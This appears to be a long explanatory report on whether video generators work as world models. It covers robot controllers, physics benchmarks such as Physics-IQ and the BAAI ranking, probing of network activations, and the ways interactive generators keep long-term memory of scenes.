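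Some controllers don't predict images while they work. Fast-WAM, for example, learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it controls a robot. In simulated tests it came close to LingBot-VA, which does generate video and had 16,000 hours of additional robot training. Predicting the future may therefore be most useful during training. Skipping video generation also saves time. According to Nvidia, controllers that generate video take between 590 and 800 milliseconds to produce a set of movements, compared with about 190 for Pi-0.5. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 124.

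Nobody has yet shown that these controllers are better because they predict the future. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of tests, found none that runs both a direct controller and one that predicts and then plans, under the same closed-loop conditions, and reports the difference for each skill. Nvidia itself still uses hand-written physics. Docca describes robots that use conventional simulation to practise aligning gears and connecting cables, tasks where small errors in contact matter most.

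### How much the action data adds

The table from *World-in-World* allows a rough estimate of how much a passive generator contributes. Wan2.1 with text prompts alone produced about 65% of the total improvement in recognition and 28% in navigation. For the large version of Wan2.2, which was trained on much more internet video, the shares were 76% and 69%. The rest came with action inputs and extra training. In object handling, the generators produced no measurable improvement until they had the extra training.

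The computation needed for training suggests a similar division. Nvidia estimates that training a video model of DreamZero's size and then teaching it to act would take about $51 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, with about $9 \times 10^{21}$ of them in the second stage. By this estimate, more than four-fifths of the computation goes into learning from video before the robot's actions enter the training. The first-stage figure is based on the amount of training data used for a different video model, and computation is only a rough guide to how much a model learns.

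The answer depends on the kind of action. Ordinary video constantly shows how the view changes as a camera moves, so a frozen generator with a few new layers can follow commands to walk and turn. Gripping a cup depends on forces that no camera records and on the particular robot's shape and strength. Video of human hands helps with gripping, as GR00T 2 shows, but only alongside thousands of hours of robot data.

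A model meant to help an agent choose must respond to actions, because even a perfect passive prediction can give the wrong answer, as the 97% prediction did in the yellow-light example. A text-to-video generator meets this requirement loosely, through its prompt, but it lacks an exact input for actions and enough examples of what follows from unusual ones. Developers have repeatedly added both without starting from scratch. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 already takes text, video and action data in a single system, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*, so it can make passive or action-conditioned predictions, depending on what the user supplies.

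## Do video generators learn how the physical world works?

When developers add action inputs to a text-to-video generator, the converted model keeps most of what the generator learned, including its mistakes. If the generator lets cups sink through tables, a robot that plans with the converted model will plan as if real cups did the same. OpenAI listed many such mistakes in the first version of Sora, and supporters of scaling expect them to disappear as models grow.

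Whether physical errors in generated video are disappearing depends on what researchers measure. A clip can look right but violate physical law. A network can also produce clips that obey the law in familiar scenes without having an internal representation of it that would work in unfamiliar ones. People often present evidence that clips look right as proof that they obey physical law and that the network has learned it.

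### A stone in melting ice

A test that Einsia AI released in October 2026 shows how much generating video can differ from understanding physical laws. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026) describes one example, in which a floating block of ice with a stone inside slowly melts.

The water level should be lower once the ice has melted. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so if the ice weighs 900 grams and the stone 100 grams, the block displaces 1,000 cubic centimetres. After melting, the ice adds 900 cubic centimetres of water, and the stone on the bottom takes up only its own volume, say 40, for a total of 940.

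A generated clip in which the water level wrongly stays the same could look perfect, and catching the mistake requires a calculation or a film of the real thing. Even if the clip is correct, the generator may not have learned how floating works, because its training data may include many videos of this classroom demonstration. Replacing the stone with a piece of cork of the same weight would help distinguish the two explanations. Cork still floats after the ice melts, so the level should stay the same.

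The best model in Einsia AI's test scored only 57 points.

Many tests of physical law use a checklist instead of an exact answer. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a generator one point for each of five rules its clip follows. Objects must not, for example, move without a force, pass through each other or float in the air. A checklist catches gross errors but misses wrong quantities. A ball takes about half a second to fall 1.25 metres. If gravity in the clip is half as strong, the fall takes about 0.7 seconds, or 17 frames instead of 12 at 24 frames per second. The clip could still earn its point for gravity because nothing floats.

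### Collisions in a two-dimensional world

In *How far is video generation from world model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on clips from a two-dimensional simulator, where simple objects move in straight lines, fly in arcs and collide according to the equations of classical mechanics. Because those equations determine the correct motion, they could measure how a generated ball moved and compare it with how it should have moved.

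The researchers tested the generators on three kinds of case. Some resembled the training clips, some combined familiar objects and movements in new ways, and some had speeds or sizes outside the training range. The generators were almost perfect on the familiar cases, and they improved on the new combinations as the team increased the variety of the training data. But they failed outside the training range, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind fixed this.

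The failures suggest what the generators had learned instead of the rule. For a ball in steady motion, the rule is

$$x_t = x_0 + vt$$

where $x_0$ is the starting position, $v$ the speed and $t$ the number of time steps. Suppose the training speeds run from 1 to 4 and the test speed is 6. A network that has learned the rule puts the ball 60 units from its start after ten steps. A network that imitates the closest training clip slows the ball to 4 and puts it at 40. Kang and colleagues found the second pattern, which they call "case-based" generalisation. When they trained on fast balls and tested on slow ones, the slow balls tended to speed up. If the training clips also included mirror images, a slow ball sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

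The generators also imitated some training clips more readily than others, depending mostly on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares might therefore turn a blue ball into a square. This ranking is a poor basis for physics, because speed matters far more than colour for predicting a collision.

This is good evidence that a network can predict video accurately without finding the underlying law, which undermines the argument from prediction to simulation. It is weaker evidence about commercial generators, because Kang and colleagues trained their networks only on simple shapes, while Veo and Kling were trained on videos of balls moving at almost every speed that people film. A large enough collection of video may leave very little outside the training range for ordinary scenes, as supporters of scaling can argue, but this is less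 likely for rare scenes such as near-collisions, where a self-driving car most needs a simulator.

### Filming real experiments

Simulated balls also look nothing like the video that commercial generators learn from, so a generator might fail because the images are unfamiliar. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed real experiments instead. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios covering solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes before it should fall.

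The team filmed each scenario twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It then has to generate the remaining five seconds.

To compare the result with the real recording, a program marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next. Three of the four measures concern the overlap between the marked areas. The simplest ignores timing:

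$$\text{spatial overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Here $M_{\text{real}}$ is the area where something moved in the real video, and $M_{\text{gen}}$ is the same area in the generated one. If each covers 100 squares of a grid and they share 50, the overlap is 50 divided by 150, or one third. The other two overlap measures also account for when the movement happened or how much there was. The fourth measure compares pixel values directly.

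Dominoes never fall exactly the same way twice, so the two real takes had an average spatial overlap of only 0.678. Motamed and colleagues scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100.

They tested separately whether the generated clips looked real. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can process video, to pick the generated clip from a pair showing the same scenario, one real and one generated. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a score near 50% means that Gemini could not reliably tell the two apart. The table has results for four of the eight systems.

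| Generator | Starting input | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini picked out the generated clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

A generator can look very realistic and still do badly on physics measures. Sora's clips were by far the hardest to tell from real ones, yet Sora had the lowest physics score of the eight systems. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. But with only eight systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

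Sora's low score partly reflects camera cuts rather than errors in physics. The prompt asked for a fixed camera, but Sora often cut to another angle, which changes nearly every pixel. If the real movement covers 5% of the picture and the program marks the entire generated picture as moving, the overlap cannot exceed 0.05, even if the dominoes fall realistically. Motamed and colleagues expected a version of Sora that kept the camera still to score much higher.

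Sora also had only one frame to work from. A single picture of a rolling ball doesn't show its speed, so the generator has to guess part of the state. VideoPoet scored 29.5 with several frames but 20.3 with one, which suggests that having only one frame lowers the score.

Individual clips show the errors more clearly. When a burning match was lowered into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 added a candle, which the match then lit. Each frame looked fine, but the sequence was impossible. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it started generating, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green. This resembles the nearest-example behaviour that Kang and colleagues found. VideoPoet, however, accurately generated a brush smearing paint on glass. Motamed and colleagues concluded that physical understanding was "severely limited", but they were optimistic that predicting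 video could improve it.

### The audit of 2026

Physics-IQ became a standard test, and developers began to use it to improve their models. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, then checked whether it measured physics. They found 69 unclear prompts among the 198 test videos. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed. A generator would lose points for showing the ball stop before it reached the duck, even though that was a reasonable outcome. In 59 videos, the program had also counted movement unrelated to the experiment.

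Rädsch and colleagues hold that a person who reads a prompt and sees the first frame should be able to predict the outcome, but the prompt must not state it. They rewrote the prompts accordingly, adapted them to each generator's recommended format and removed irrelevant movement.

They also scored each experiment separately and averaged the results. The original method divided a generator's total overlap across all experiments by the total natural overlap between takes, so experiments with closely matching takes counted for more. Suppose two takes of one experiment overlap by 0.8 and two takes of another by 0.2, and a generator achieves 0.4 and 0.2. The original method gives $(0.4 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6$. The new method gives 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. The change raised every generator's score but didn't affect their ranking.

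The other corrections did change the ranking. Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer generators that start from an image, and 4 of the 15 pairs reversed order. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, behind xAI's Grok Imagine and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. P-Video fell from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most from the better prompts, largely because it stopped moving the camera, but it rose only from sixth to fifth.

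That is a modest result for a model that OpenAI presented as a large step towards simulating reality, although the missed basketball shot in OpenAI's announcement showed a different kind of scene. In the audit, Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A company can change an online service without notice, so a commercial generator's score applies only to the date of the test.

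### Veo 3 and problems outside its training

In September 2025, Google DeepMind researchers, three of whom had also worked on Physics-IQ, made a much more favourable case. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on a wide range of visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning without extra training for any of them. The tasks included outlining objects, solving mazes and showing how materials behave. For each task, the team supplied a prompt and Veo generated an eight-second video, for example of a dot moving through a maze.

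Veo 3 could do many of these things, and it did them better than Veo 2, which Google had released only about six months earlier. The team compares this to the moment when language models stopped needing a separate system for each task. It aims to show that such abilities can arise from training on video, and one sufficiently capable generator is enough to show that. But this doesn't establish how often Veo gets the physics right, which is information a planner would need.

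In Veo, a language model rewrites the prompt before the video generator receives it. The team acknowledges that the language model probably solves some of the tasks, and it treats the two models as a single system. For example, if a user asks what happens when someone lets go of an apple, and the rewritten prompt says that the apple falls to the ground, the generator only has to illustrate that sentence.

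Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical a month later in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their benchmark, MME-CoF, tests "chain-of-frame" reasoning, in which a generator works through a problem frame by frame, as a language model might in sentences. The generators showed promise over short periods, keeping scenes spatially coherent, picking out the right details and producing consistent local movement. They did worse at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. Guo and colleagues call them "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but see a use for them alongside models built for reasoning.

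The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues looked for abilities, while Guo and colleagues asked whether those abilities were reliable. Neither study tests physics separately from other skills, so a generator that fails at abstract logic may still have learned how water pours, and solving a maze doesn't show that it has learned anything about friction. The pattern in MME-CoF is consistent with a network that has learned many local regularities. One domino knocking over its neighbour is a common sight, but predicting where the twentieth will land requires getting every earlier step right.

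### Looking inside the network

All of these tests judge a generator by its output, which can mislead. A network may represent a scene correctly but draw it badly, or it may draw the scene correctly from a remembered example. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple, where the generator may have understood the dynamics of the scene or may only have followed an instruction in the prompt to make the apple fall.

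The paper contrasts this with world models in reinforcement learning, which typically have an explicit state. In the 2018 system, a researcher could inspect the list of numbers the memory network carried from one step to the next. A video generator has no such list, so researchers have to check whether a state has formed in its activations, the numbers it computes while generating.

The usual tool is a probe. To look for depth, a researcher runs scenes with known depths through the network, records the activations $h$ for each part of the picture, and fits a simple formula:

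$$\hat{d} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the estimated depth, and $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the researcher adjusts. If the formula also gives the right depth for new scenes, the activations contain information about depth in an easily readable form. The formula has to be simple because a powerful probe could compute the depth by itself.

A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. To show that, a researcher has to change the activations so that the probe reads a different depth, and see whether the picture changes to match. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) did both with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without depth measurements. A simple probe could read depth from its activations early in noise removal, when the picture was still hard to make out, and changing the activations changed the layout of the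 finished image. The network had therefore learned to represent one property of the scene, its depth, and used it to generate the image.

Depth is a fairly easy case because it is a matter of geometry and its effects are visible in every picture. Speed requires several frames, and mass or friction often shows only when objects touch. In an equivalent experiment for mass, a researcher would film two boxes that look the same but have different weights, show a generator how each reacts to a push, and probe its activations for the weight. The researcher would then alter those activations and check whether the lighter box behaves like the heavier one in a new collision. Passing this test would show that the generator does much more than memorize pictures.

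Outsiders can do such experiments only on generators whose weights are public, such as Wan or HunyuanVideo. The companies behind the generators with the best output, such as Veo and Kling, do not let anyone else read the models' activations.

LingBot-World's frozen network could already show how a view changes as the camera moves. This is some indirect evidence that video generators learn how the physical world works, but again it is more about geometry than about forces.

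Some robotics companies doubt that video is enough. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, two of the six speakers were 90% confident that the video-only route has a serious problem in building an understanding of the physical world, according to 虎嗅's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026). Another predicted that touch would become the real dividing line between world models and video generators. These speakers work for companies that build robots or models for robots, so they have an interest in this view. But a box that looks the same whether it is full or empty is a real example of what video can miss, because lifting it would immediately reveal the difference.

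According to *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026), present video generators have learned statistical regularities that accompany physical behaviour, but they don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. This is accurate, but no learned model is likely to meet the standard of enforcing those laws. A practised driver doesn't enforce the laws of motion either and can still predict where the car will stop. It is more useful to measure how large the generators' errors are and whether they grow in unfamiliar situations.

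### The Beijing ranking of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published a ranking of 16 world models. Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32 points, according to 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026). The test has 1,113 items and measures 14 abilities with 31 indicators. It mainly targets world models that generate video.

The score is a composite, so it doesn't mean that Kling obeyed physical law 53% of the time. Neither 智东西 nor 钛媒体, which also covered the ranking, explains how BAAI scored each clip or weighted the indicators. Kling scored less than five points above the average for closed models, which was 48.7. Open models averaged 30.3, more than 18 points below the closed average, and the best of them, MiniMax H3, ranked eighth.

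BAAI reported that the models were still weak in several areas, including understanding space, physical laws and causes, and working out postures and forces under constraints. This agrees with the earlier tests, even though these generators are much newer. The scores can't be used to show how much generators have improved since 2025, because 53 points here and 29.5 on Physics-IQ are on different scales.

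Knowing physics in words appears to be separate from learning it from video. BAAI also tested 30 models on questions about images and robots, and they averaged 83.8 for scientific understanding but only 37.8 for short-term memory. A language model that does well on such questions could rewrite a video generator's prompt to include the right outcome, which would raise the generator's score without changing what it had learned from video.

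Who judges the clips also matters. In Physion-Eval, a test from March 2026, people could spot a physical glitch in the vast majority of generated videos, while the best AI judge noticed only a fraction of them. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* cites this result to argue that AI judges can't yet be trusted to assess physics. Reka has its own benchmark to promote, but the result is a good reason to check whether people or models did the scoring for any leaderboard.

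Other tests from 2026 also distinguish visual quality from correct behavior. *WorldExam* (Yang, 2026) found that high visual quality and following explicit instructions do not guarantee that a generated world reacts properly. Models that take language commands were better at interaction but followed complex controls less faithfully. Meituan LongCat's *WBench* tested 20 models in 289 multi-turn sessions. An earlier version, Kling 3.0, led overall, but no model was best in every respect.

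The press reports on BAAI's ranking do not specify which of Kling's modes BAAI tested, and the mode matters under the April definition. If Kling received only written prompts, it performed the task that Zeng and colleagues exclude. If it received a picture with an instruction, it did something close to what they call basic interactive generation. Either way, BAAI counts Kling as a world model, although researchers at the company that makes Kling helped write the definition. BAAI did not adopt the definition, so this is not a contradiction, but it shows how little the definition has affected others' use of the term.

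In June, BAAI's own head, Wang Zhongyuan, told a reporter that many existing evaluations focused on video generation, which did not represent the core ability of a world model, according to 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026). The wider system that BAAI launched in November includes rankings for robots in simulation and on real hardware, but the list it labels "world models" still consists mainly of video generators.

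### Whether the answer matters to the definition

Zeng and colleagues grant that generating video shows some understanding of physics, but they exclude text-to-video generators because of their input, so more accurate physics would not make these generators world models under their definition.

Physics-IQ and its successor both start from a real picture or clip, because the words "a ball rolls towards a duck" have no single correct continuation. So the best evidence about what generators know comes from a mode in which they do receive perceptual input, and the team's stated reason for excluding them doesn't apply. In the text-only mode that the team does exclude, physical accuracy is hard even to define beyond the kind of checklist that *WorldModelBench* uses. *PhyWorldBench* includes prompts that deliberately break the laws of physics, to see whether a generator can follow them and keep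 the rest of the scene consistent. This tests whether physics and instructions are separate in the model, but there is no recording to compare the result with.

OpenAI's position depends on whether video generators learn physics. If scaling up a generator only gives it a larger stock of remembered cases, scaling is not a path to a general simulator. The evidence so far is mixed. Generators capture much of how scenes look from different positions and how common materials move, but they are unreliable on quantities, long chains of events and unusual situations. Nobody outside the companies knows what the best generators represent internally.

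In the older technical sense, as in Baidu's standard, physical accuracy determines how good a world model is, but not whether something is one. The memory network in the 2018 Doom experiment often got the number of monsters wrong, but it was still a world model because it predicted the results of actions. The findings therefore matter most for the systems that the April definition includes. An interactive generator with poor physics has perceptual input, responds to commands and may have a long memory, but a robot that relied on its predictions would still fail at physical tasks such as holding a cup.

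Wang thinks the industry should not worry too much about what counts as a true world model. He told 智东西 that what matters is whether a system works in the physical world successfully, reliably and cheaply, and quoted the Chinese saying that a good cat is one that catches mice, whatever its colour. That is sensible advice for a company choosing a model for its robots, but it doesn't help someone drawing up a ranking, who first has to decide which systems to include.

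## How much memory does a world model need?

Even a video generator with perfect physics will lose a table that leaves the frame if it keeps no record of where the table was. In a generated navigation video from a February 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues, the camera moves left and then returns, but objects from the original scene are gone. The team concludes that such models mainly predict the next frame and lack effective long-term memory.

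### Why objects vanish

A generator can only use the frames in its context window, the part of the past it receives as input. According to *GROME* (2026), scenes degrade once they leave this window.

*ReWorld* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive model from Alibaba and a Hong Kong university's Guangzhou campus. Its video runs at 24 frames per second, or 1,440 frames a minute, and its working memory has room for about 8 seconds, or 190 frames. If it kept only the latest frames, after a minute it would hold about 13% of what the user had seen.

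Suppose a table leaves the picture at second 5 and the camera turns back at second 40. The generator's window covers seconds 32 to 40, and none of those frames shows the table. The generator has to fill in that part of the room without them, and could plausibly generate an empty floor.

A longer window soon exceeds the available memory. ReWorld ran out of memory when Chen and colleagues kept the full history beyond 32 seconds. *WorldPager* (2026) reports that a consumer graphics card ran out after 16 seconds of video. Moving the stored data to the computer's main memory extended this to 2.8 minutes. Generation failed at 4.3 minutes regardless of where the data was stored, because the model had no labels for later positions in time.

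### Compressing the past

One remedy is to summarise old frames. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite-World*, do this with latent frames, each of which represents about four frames of video:

1. The system divides a long history into five chunks of 64 latent frames. The chunks overlap unless the history has reached its maximum of 320.
2. A compression network reduces each chunk to 16 latent frames, which makes 80 in total.
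3. The same network reduces these 80 to 20.
4. The generator receives the 20, the latest frame and the user's command, and produces the next piece of video.

Without compression, an 80-gigabyte chip ran out of memory after just over 180 frames. With it, memory use levelled off at about 45 gigabytes, even beyond 1,300 frames.

The compressor has to learn which details to keep, so Wu and colleagues trained it together with the generator. If it discards a table and the camera later returns to it, the prediction error rises. The compressor can learn from this error only when the training videos revisit earlier places, which ordinary footage seldom does. In a pilot study, 100 suitable videos were enough to teach a model to restore a scene, and using 1,000 added little. But a model trained on histories of up to four chunks collapsed when it had to continue to six. The team therefore filmed 30 minutes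 of long walks that often returned to earlier places.

Thirty volunteers made 300 comparisons between Infinite-World and four rivals. Infinite-World had an average rank of 1.92 for memory, where lower is better, and the rivals had between 2.43 and 2.98. These ranks reflect overall impressions, so they don't show how many objects persisted. The headline length of 1,000 frames would last 42 seconds at 24 frames per second, or 63 seconds at 16.

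### Retrieving frames by camera position

A system can also keep old frames intact and look up the relevant ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlay*, describe a model from Tencent and two universities that generates 16 frames at a time. If a user walks away from a door and turns back, it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the most recent chunks of video, which keep the motion smooth.
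2. It searches the older chunks for views that overlap with the one it is about to generate, and also considers how far apart the cameras were. This finds the frames that show the door.
3. It renumbers the retrieved frames as if they were recent. A transformer labels frames with their position in time, and distant frames tend to lose influence.
4. It generates the next 16 frames from this reassembled context.

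To test the model, Sun and colleagues sent the camera along a path and back, and compared each frame on the return with the matching frame from the way out. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

MSE is the average squared difference between pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A higher PSNR means a closer match. The table also shows each score as a typical pixel error and includes MEt3R, which measures 3D consistency (lower is better).

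| System | Memory | PSNR | Typical pixel error | MEt3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay | Retrieved frames | 18.94 | 11% | 0.133 |
| Gen3C | Stored 3D scene | 15.37 | 17% | 0.187 |
| Hunyuan-GameCraft | None beyond recent context | 10.09 | 31% | 0.305 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | None beyond recent context | 9.57 | 33% | 0.367 |

Memory clearly helps, although these "long-term" tests start at 250 frames, or just over 10 seconds at WorldPlay's speed. Sun and colleagues put the model's limit at about 30 seconds. They also warn that retrieval can fail when something blocks the view. Two cameras on opposite sides of a wall may point at the same spot, but a frame from one doesn't help the model generate what the other should show.

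An archive of old frames grows with the video, so ReWorld keeps at most 30 "landmarks" and retrieves the six nearest to the current camera position. Chen and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives on out-and-back journeys, using structural similarity, which is 1 when two pictures are identical.

| Length of journey | Full history | Landmarks | Recent frames only |
|---|---|---|---|
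| 16 seconds | 0.446 | 0.436 | 0.413 |
| 32 seconds | 0.423 | 0.393 | 0.369 |
| 48 seconds | Out of memory | 0.394 | 0.351 |
| 64 seconds | Out of memory | 0.375 | 0.348 |

Landmarks do help at 64 seconds, but only slightly. All the versions kept the opening moments of the video, which may have helped the one that otherwise kept only recent frames. Even the version with the full history scored just 0.446 after 16 seconds, so having the right frames available doesn't guarantee that the generator reproduces them.

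Chen and colleagues also found that two of the April definition's conditions can interfere with each other. When they gave the model a direct input for camera commands, its rotation error fell from 17.7 to 13.2 degrees, but its similarity score on returning also fell, from 0.390 to 0.338. Training different parts of the network on short and long histories reversed most of the drop in similarity.

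### Storing a 3D scene

Gen3C stores geometry instead of relying on old frames alone. It builds a 3D scene from depth estimates and draws it from the new camera position. The generator then fills in any areas missing from the earlier frames. If the user walks around a table, the program can calculate where the table's corners should appear.

The calculation can be no more accurate than the stored scene. Sun and colleagues attribute Gen3C's errors to inaccurate depth estimates and poor alignment. *GSExplorer* (2026) notes that the generated camera also may not move exactly as commanded. If the user orders a 90-degree turn and the video shows only 80 degrees, a program that relies on the command will store the door 10 degrees from where the user saw it. GSExplorer instead estimates the camera's position from the generated video and filters out inconsistent geometry before updating the scene.

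A model can also combine retrieval with geometry. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) describes a model that attaches small patches of earlier images to positions in 3D space and retrieves only those visible from the new viewpoint. The model runs at up to 20 frames per second on a single graphics processor.

### The best results of late 2026

The most useful comparison is *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). It tested eight interactive models on 60 journeys that returned either to an earlier view or to the same scene from a new angle. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the first picture with the picture on return and gave scores from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models.

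| Model | Same scene, earlier view | Geometry, earlier view | Same scene, new angle | Geometry, new angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.947 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.520 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.907 | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.383 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.390 | 0.183 | 0.413 | 0.163 |

Google's Genie 3 led on every measure, and HY-WorldPlay, the openly available WorldPlay model, usually came second. These results call for some caution because the judge was also a Google model. Si and colleagues compared its judgments with people's preferences and found reasonable agreement, but less on some of the new angles. They also found cases in which Genie 3 returned to a completely different scene.

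Matrix-Game 3.5 did far better in a separate test, where each model received a real recording as its history and generated only the last few seconds. It had the best average scores in that test for geometry from new angles. When it generated the whole journey, its memory contained its own earlier mistakes.

A model can also score well on consistency by barely moving. Chen and colleagues found that HY-WorldPlay had the strongest memory scores among ReWorld's rivals but covered the least visual ground, 210 pixels compared with 332 to 834 for the others. *MemoBench* (2026), which tests whether objects reappear after leaving the picture, reports the same problem with models that can't control the camera and produce nearly still video. No model scored above 0.6 on the test.

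### Memory as part of the state

All these remedies are meant to preserve what a scene looked like, but a world can also change out of view. If a candle is burning when the camera turns away, it should be shorter when the camera returns ten minutes later, so a perfect copy of the old frame would be wrong. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tests both preservation and change. HY-WorldPlay scored highest on all seven measures for things that stay the same, but started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show. *MBench* (2026) also found that current systems handle out-of-view changes poorly.

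The theory behind world models explains what is missing. If the state is complete, the past adds nothing:

$$p(s_{t+1} | s_1, \dots, s_t, a_1, \dots, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)$$

In noughts and crosses, the board shows everything needed to predict the result of a move, so a model of the game needs no memory. In chess, a photograph of the board isn't enough, because castling depends on whether the king has moved. A program can keep the list of moves or add that one fact to its state.

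An agent that sees only part of its environment has to carry an estimate forward. The standard form is a belief, $b_t(s)$, the probability the agent gives to each possible state. After an action and a new observation, the agent updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto p(o_{t+1} | s') \sum_s p(s' | s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts how the world may have changed, and the first factor corrects the prediction using the new observation. The sign $\propto$ means the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

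A driver needs both a record of the past and a prediction of what has happened since. Suppose the driver is 90% sure of having glimpsed a traffic cone that is too low to show in the mirror, so checking the mirror again doesn't change that estimate. If there is a 10% chance that an attendant has since removed the cone, the probability that it is still there falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A model with only the current view would have no record of the cone, while one that only retrieves the old frame would still show it as certain to be there.

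The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) observes that most current methods store what was visible and that few explicitly model changes out of view. *Programmable World Model* (2026) describes an alternative, resembling Feng and colleagues' web worlds, in which a small engine updates the facts and a video model draws the result. The burning candle can then get shorter while it is out of view. Such a system needs no separate archive for the facts in its state.

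On this view, long-term memory is part of having an adequate state. The April paper's own formulas are consistent with this, since Zeng and colleagues say that the state "intrinsically incorporates memory storage". Similarly, one network in the 2018 system both summarised the past and predicted the next step. If long-term memory were a separate condition, a perfect model of noughts and crosses would not count as a world model, even though it doesn't need long-term memory.

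The team can reasonably reply that its definition covers whole systems, not only predictors. A household robot also has to remember its instructions and which plans it has already tried. These facts belong to the agent more than to the room, so a model of the room could be complete without them. Listing memory separately is also a useful warning to developers who treat the last few seconds of video as the state.

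### How long is long-term?

The April definition sets no minimum duration, and neither does OpenWorldLib's Memory module. A threshold of one minute shows how much depends on this.

If staying consistent for a minute is enough, Genie 3 has a good case for meeting the memory condition when it returns to earlier views. WorldPlay does not, because its limit is about 30 seconds. But the first Sora could also meet the condition, because every part of its minute-long clips could draw on every other part. Only the definition's other conditions could then exclude Sora.

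If a minute is too short, hardly any interactive video model has been shown to qualify. The journeys in *SceneMemBench* last at most 60 seconds, and most of the other memory tests that Si and colleagues list also last a minute or less. The definition would then describe a goal for future systems, which fits the team's description of a world model as a level of capability to aim for. But it would exclude the interactive generators at the centre of its task list as well as text-to-video generators.

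No single duration suits every use. A minute of memory may be enough to park a car, but a robot looking for keys it saw at breakfast needs to remember them for hours. Baidu's standard avoids the problem by setting no minimum and using persistence as a measure of quality instead.

Video length is a poor measure of memory. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) evaluates memory by whether the same objects and layout are still present at the end. LingBot-World 2.0 has no fixed limit on session length, but it had some of the lowest scores for returning to an earlier view. A threshold would have to measure how long an object has been out of view, because a model can show the same wall for an hour without remembering anything.
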